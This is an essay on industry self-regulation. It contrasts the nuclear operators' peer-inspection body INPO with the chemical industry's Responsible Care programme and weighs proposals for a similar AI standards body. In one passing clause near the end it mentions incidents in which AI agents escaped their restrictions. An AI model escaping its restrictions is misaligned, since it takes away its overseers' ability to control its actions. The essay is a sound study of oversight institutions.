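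King and Lenox describe an industry's reputation as a second commons, in addition to the air and water that its plants pollute. A bad accident at one company damages the reputation of every company in the industry.

Large companies have more reason to protect their industry's reputation. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and prevents an expected loss of 50 in the industry's sales. A company with a fifth of those sales saves 10, so the precaution is worthwhile, but a company with a twentieth saves only 2.5. King and Lenox did find that larger and better-known chemical companies were more likely to join their industry's programme.

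A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to keep quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactors, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out, and other nuclear companies pressed them to settle (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). The settlement kept the rest of the evidence out of court, which protected the industry's reputation.

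### How nuclear operators police one another

In December 1979, nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). David Victor, a professor of public policy, recalls in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that it began as an informal arrangement with no binding rules. It now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

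1. All the established operators of American reactors belong. They also own an insurer together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which sells policies only to INPO members.
2. INPO's inspectors, some of them from other operators, visit each plant and give its owner a report card and recommendations.
3. Every year, chief executives meet in a closed session and see a ranking of the operators from best to worst, as Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes.
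4. NEIL uses the inspection results when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant can cost more to insure.
5. If an operator still doesn't improve, INPO can tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, which can revoke the plant's licence.

These steps are graduated sanctions, from embarrassment in front of other executives to the loss of the plant. INPO has seldom gone to the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox count two occasions by 2000, one of which led the NRC to order a shutdown. Trout describes a case in which INPO got two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

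Insurance alone had not led the operators to police one another. Before the accident, they already had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a shareholder-owned insurer. Since 1975, federal law had also made them share the cost of any major accident above that cover. Trout concludes that mutual insurers, which are owned by their customers, are better at solving this kind of problem. He may be right, but NEIL and INPO were both founded after the accident, so the shock of it could explain much of the change.

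### Are the plants safer because of INPO?

The main study of INPO is Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, named after the operators' sense that one company's disaster would ruin them all. Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Victor agrees and adds that it improved the industry's economic performance, though he sits on INPO's advisory board.

The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, but this is weaker evidence for self-regulation than it seems. If the chance of one were 2 percent a year, the country would still have a 39 percent chance of going 47 years without one. Regulation and enforcement also became stricter after 1979, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. Because all the operators joined INPO, researchers can't compare its members with similar companies that stayed out.

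The nuclear industry also had some serious failures. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing from at least 62 plants. Some concerned problems that the NRC had declared resolved as early as 1978. POGO was criticising the NRC, but INPO had been inspecting the same plants for more than 15 years. In 2002, a worker at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large rust hole in the top of the reactor vessel. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, called it the country's closest brush with disaster since 1979.

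INPO keeps its ratings confidential, which probably makes operators more willing to admit mistakes. But people who live near a plant can't find out how it ranks, and independent experts can't check what INPO's inspectors missed. The secrecy is tolerable mainly because the NRC inspects plants itself.

### What the chemical companies promised

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group of about 180 companies, launched Responsible Care in 1989. Nash studied such programmes and found that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries the public sees as dangerous, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

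Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 recommended practices. The codes specified kinds of activity but not the results companies had to achieve. One called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

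Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but never had. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law often limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

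Supporters expected the programme to work without penalties because laggards would feel ashamed in front of their peers, new values would spread, and companies would learn better methods from one another. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already warned of collective-action problems. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three: adverse selection, in which poor performers join to look respectable; moral hazard, in which members make less effort once they have joined; and free riding, in which companies benefit from the efforts of others without making their own.

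### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox tested this with the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participants owned about a third of the factories.

The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant on how far its emissions were above or below that level.

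Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began. From 1990 to 1996, their scores also improved more slowly than those of non-members, by 0.045 points a year. This difference is small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of the yearly changes. When the researchers controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, the difference could have been due to chance, but few companies joined or left, so this test had little power to detect an effect.

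A second test was whether total emissions fell faster after the programme began. The table shows how many percentage points higher the yearly rate of improvement was in 1990–96 than in 1987–89.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Companies, controlling for fixed differences between them | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Plants, controlling for fixed differences between them | 19.3 | 10.7 |

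Non-members' improvement sped up more than members' in every comparison, and by a statistically significant margin each time. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing campaigners' and customers' attention to companies that had not joined.

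The result has other possible explanations. Members may have reported their early emissions more fully, or already made the easiest cuts. The codes also covered more than emissions, and members may have done better at preparing for emergencies. The study is good evidence that the programme didn't speed up its members' pollution cuts, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

The industry later changed the programme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to Lenox's follow-up research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. Members also had to follow a new security programme that outsiders would verify. Lenox still attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. King was more positive about the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise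 and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

Outside checks address the most obvious weakness, that companies graded themselves. But an auditor who approves a management system hasn't shown that emissions have fallen. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether the reformed programme worked better.

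### Why the results differed

This table compares INPO with Responsible Care as it was in the 1990s.

| Principle | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | All the established operators | About a tenth of chemical companies, with a third of the plants |
| 2. Rules that fit, with burdens to match benefits | Advice for each plant, and premiums that reflect its inspections | Each company set its own targets and pace |
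| 3. A say in the rules | Strong for operators, weak for the public | Strong for members, weak for the public |
| 4. Accountable monitors | Inspectors from INPO and other operators | Companies graded themselves |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Embarrassment, higher premiums, then the regulator | Offers of help, and an expulsion rule that nobody used |
| 6. Cheap dispute settlement | Private pressure from other operators | Meetings where members could negotiate |
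| 7. Freedom to organise | The NRC accepts INPO's role | Allowed, but competition law limited penalties |
| 8. Nested institutions | Company, INPO and regulator, with links between them | Company and association, with no regulator to enforce the codes |

The two industries' programs differed most in monitoring and sanctions. Chemical companies could join, benefit from the better image and change very little, because nobody from outside checked. This was harder for nuclear operators because engineers from other operators inspected their plants.

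King and Lenox mention three other advantages that INPO had. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, regulation reduced competition between them, and the NRC could punish those that didn't cooperate.

The type of harm probably mattered too. A meltdown ruins a very expensive reactor, so operators bear a large share of the damage themselves. Toxic emissions mostly hurt people outside the company, and they hurt the industry only if the public finds out. King and Lenox note that a trade association can respond to that threat by trying to change public opinion instead of reducing pollution. A fishing co-operative doesn't have that option, because publicity can't restore fish stocks.

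Two cases can't show which of these differences was decisive, because INPO had almost all the advantages. The measures of success also differ. Rees judged INPO on the risk of rare accidents, while King and Lenox judged Responsible Care on routine pollution. A programme could do well on one and badly on the other.

INPO also does not prove that an industry can do without a regulator. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said the body would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

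INPO's near-universal membership is now under strain. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join. This is roughly what we would expect from the chemical study, since small and little-known companies have less at stake in the industry's reputation.

### How similar is AI?

AI shares one of the nuclear industry's advantages, because a few companies control most frontier development. Peer review could also catch the mistakes that Trout considers a danger even if every developer means well. Suppose six developers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release. The chance that at least one releases such a model is about 26 percent. If each also needed approval from another developer with the same error rate, the chance would fall to about 1.5 percent. The real improvement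 would be smaller, since developers use similar tests and may have the same blind spots.

Three differences make the nuclear model harder to copy.

Nuclear operators rarely competed for the same customers, so an operator lost little by showing a visiting engineer how its plant worked. AI companies compete for customers, staff and investors. In the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), Victor doubts that many would lend key employees or risk trade secrets. He proposes that a joint body hire its own engineers at good salaries. Staffing looks manageable, because the nuclear industry's INPO borrows only about a sixth of its people. Protecting trade secrets is harder, since even METR, which doesn't sell models, had to accept heavy redactions at Anthropic.

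Nuclear inspectors also know what a well-run reactor looks like. Investigators traced the Three Mile Island accident to faulty instruments and alarms and poor emergency training, all of which engineers knew how to improve. Nobody has a comparable standard for a well-controlled AI agent, and Trout says some of the relevant research fields are only about a year old. Victor warns that inspectors who don't know what to look for can do more harm than good.

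Finally, the NRC can close a reactor, and no American agency has a similar standing power over AI models. Victor thinks the government has lost the ability to make credible threats, which would remove one of the main reasons companies regulate themselves. This slightly overstates the case, because in mid-2026 the White House temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* took the ban as proof that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. But unlike with a licence, companies can't tell in advance what they have to do to avoid a sudden ban.

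AI also hasn't had an accident like Three Mile Island. Victor doubts that any of the incidents so far, in which AI agents escaped their restrictions, was serious enough to make the companies build a strong system of self-regulation.

### Proposals for an AI version

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that researchers who drew on the nuclear industry when writing about domestic safety rules were fairly optimistic. Some wanted developers to show in advance that their risks were below a set limit, and others wanted incident reports like those in nuclear power and aviation.

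Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, would start with a law requiring the few largest developers to carry insurance against catastrophes and encouraging them to form a mutual insurer. If five equal members owned it and one caused $10 billion of insured damage, each of the other four would in effect pay $2 billion, so all five would have a reason to inspect one another. The law would stop developers from avoiding this arrangement by setting up their own insurers. It could also protect cooperation on safety from competition law. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum as a possible start, but says it has a long way to go before it resembles INPO.

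The proposal with the most industry support is for a standards body modelled instead on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers under government supervision. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested it in July 2026. According to TechCentral, AI companies would pay for the new body, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. Developers would submit frontier models, voluntarily at first, up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological and deception risks. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* quotes his plan to make passing the tests a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States.

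The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. Dario Amodei had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. But *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that by 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with the other two companies on a standards body. Stan (2026) reported the planned name two weeks later in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

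Hassabis's body would test finished models and so miss those used only internally, whereas INPO inspects how companies run their plants day to day. Victor thinks Amodei's embedded evaluators are closer to INPO's approach but lack its independence. In the Live Science article, Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath proposes combining the two approaches. Rivals would evaluate one another's models before release, independent auditors would check compliance, and the government would enforce the rules if necessary.

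### The objections

Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks self-regulation is mostly a way to avoid real regulation. In *Slippery slop*, she compares AI companies with Meta, which began to set up its own oversight around 2018. Jury trials later revealed that Meta had been concealing evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers. Khan wants officials to enforce existing laws against AI companies now, and Congress to consider mandatory tests and independent supervision. Responsible Care supports her suspicion, because its members gained respectability without cleaning up any faster than other companies.

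Bhardwaj accepts that companies could use such a body for publicity or to form a cartel. He responds that private coordination works only within a wider system of transparency and public authority. This is consistent with both cases, but it means an AI version of INPO can't substitute for a missing regulator.

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that insurers and courts assume someone can pay for harm afterwards, but nobody could pay for a catastrophe that threatened humanity. The article therefore calls for licences and independent tests before a model is used. The objection applies especially to insurance, although a mutual insurer could still encourage its members to be careful, but only up to the amount they could afford to lose.

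Any such body would also need all the leading developers to take part. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary "Paris call for AI safety and security", agreeing to some independent testing and to early warnings. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Hassabis wants his standards to apply to models from every country, but hasn't explained how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. Denying a developer access to the American market wouldn't stop it from publishing its weights elsewhere.

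A nuclear start-up that refuses to join INPO still needs a licence from the NRC to run a reactor, but an American AI developer that refused to join a standards body could train its next model without anyone's permission.
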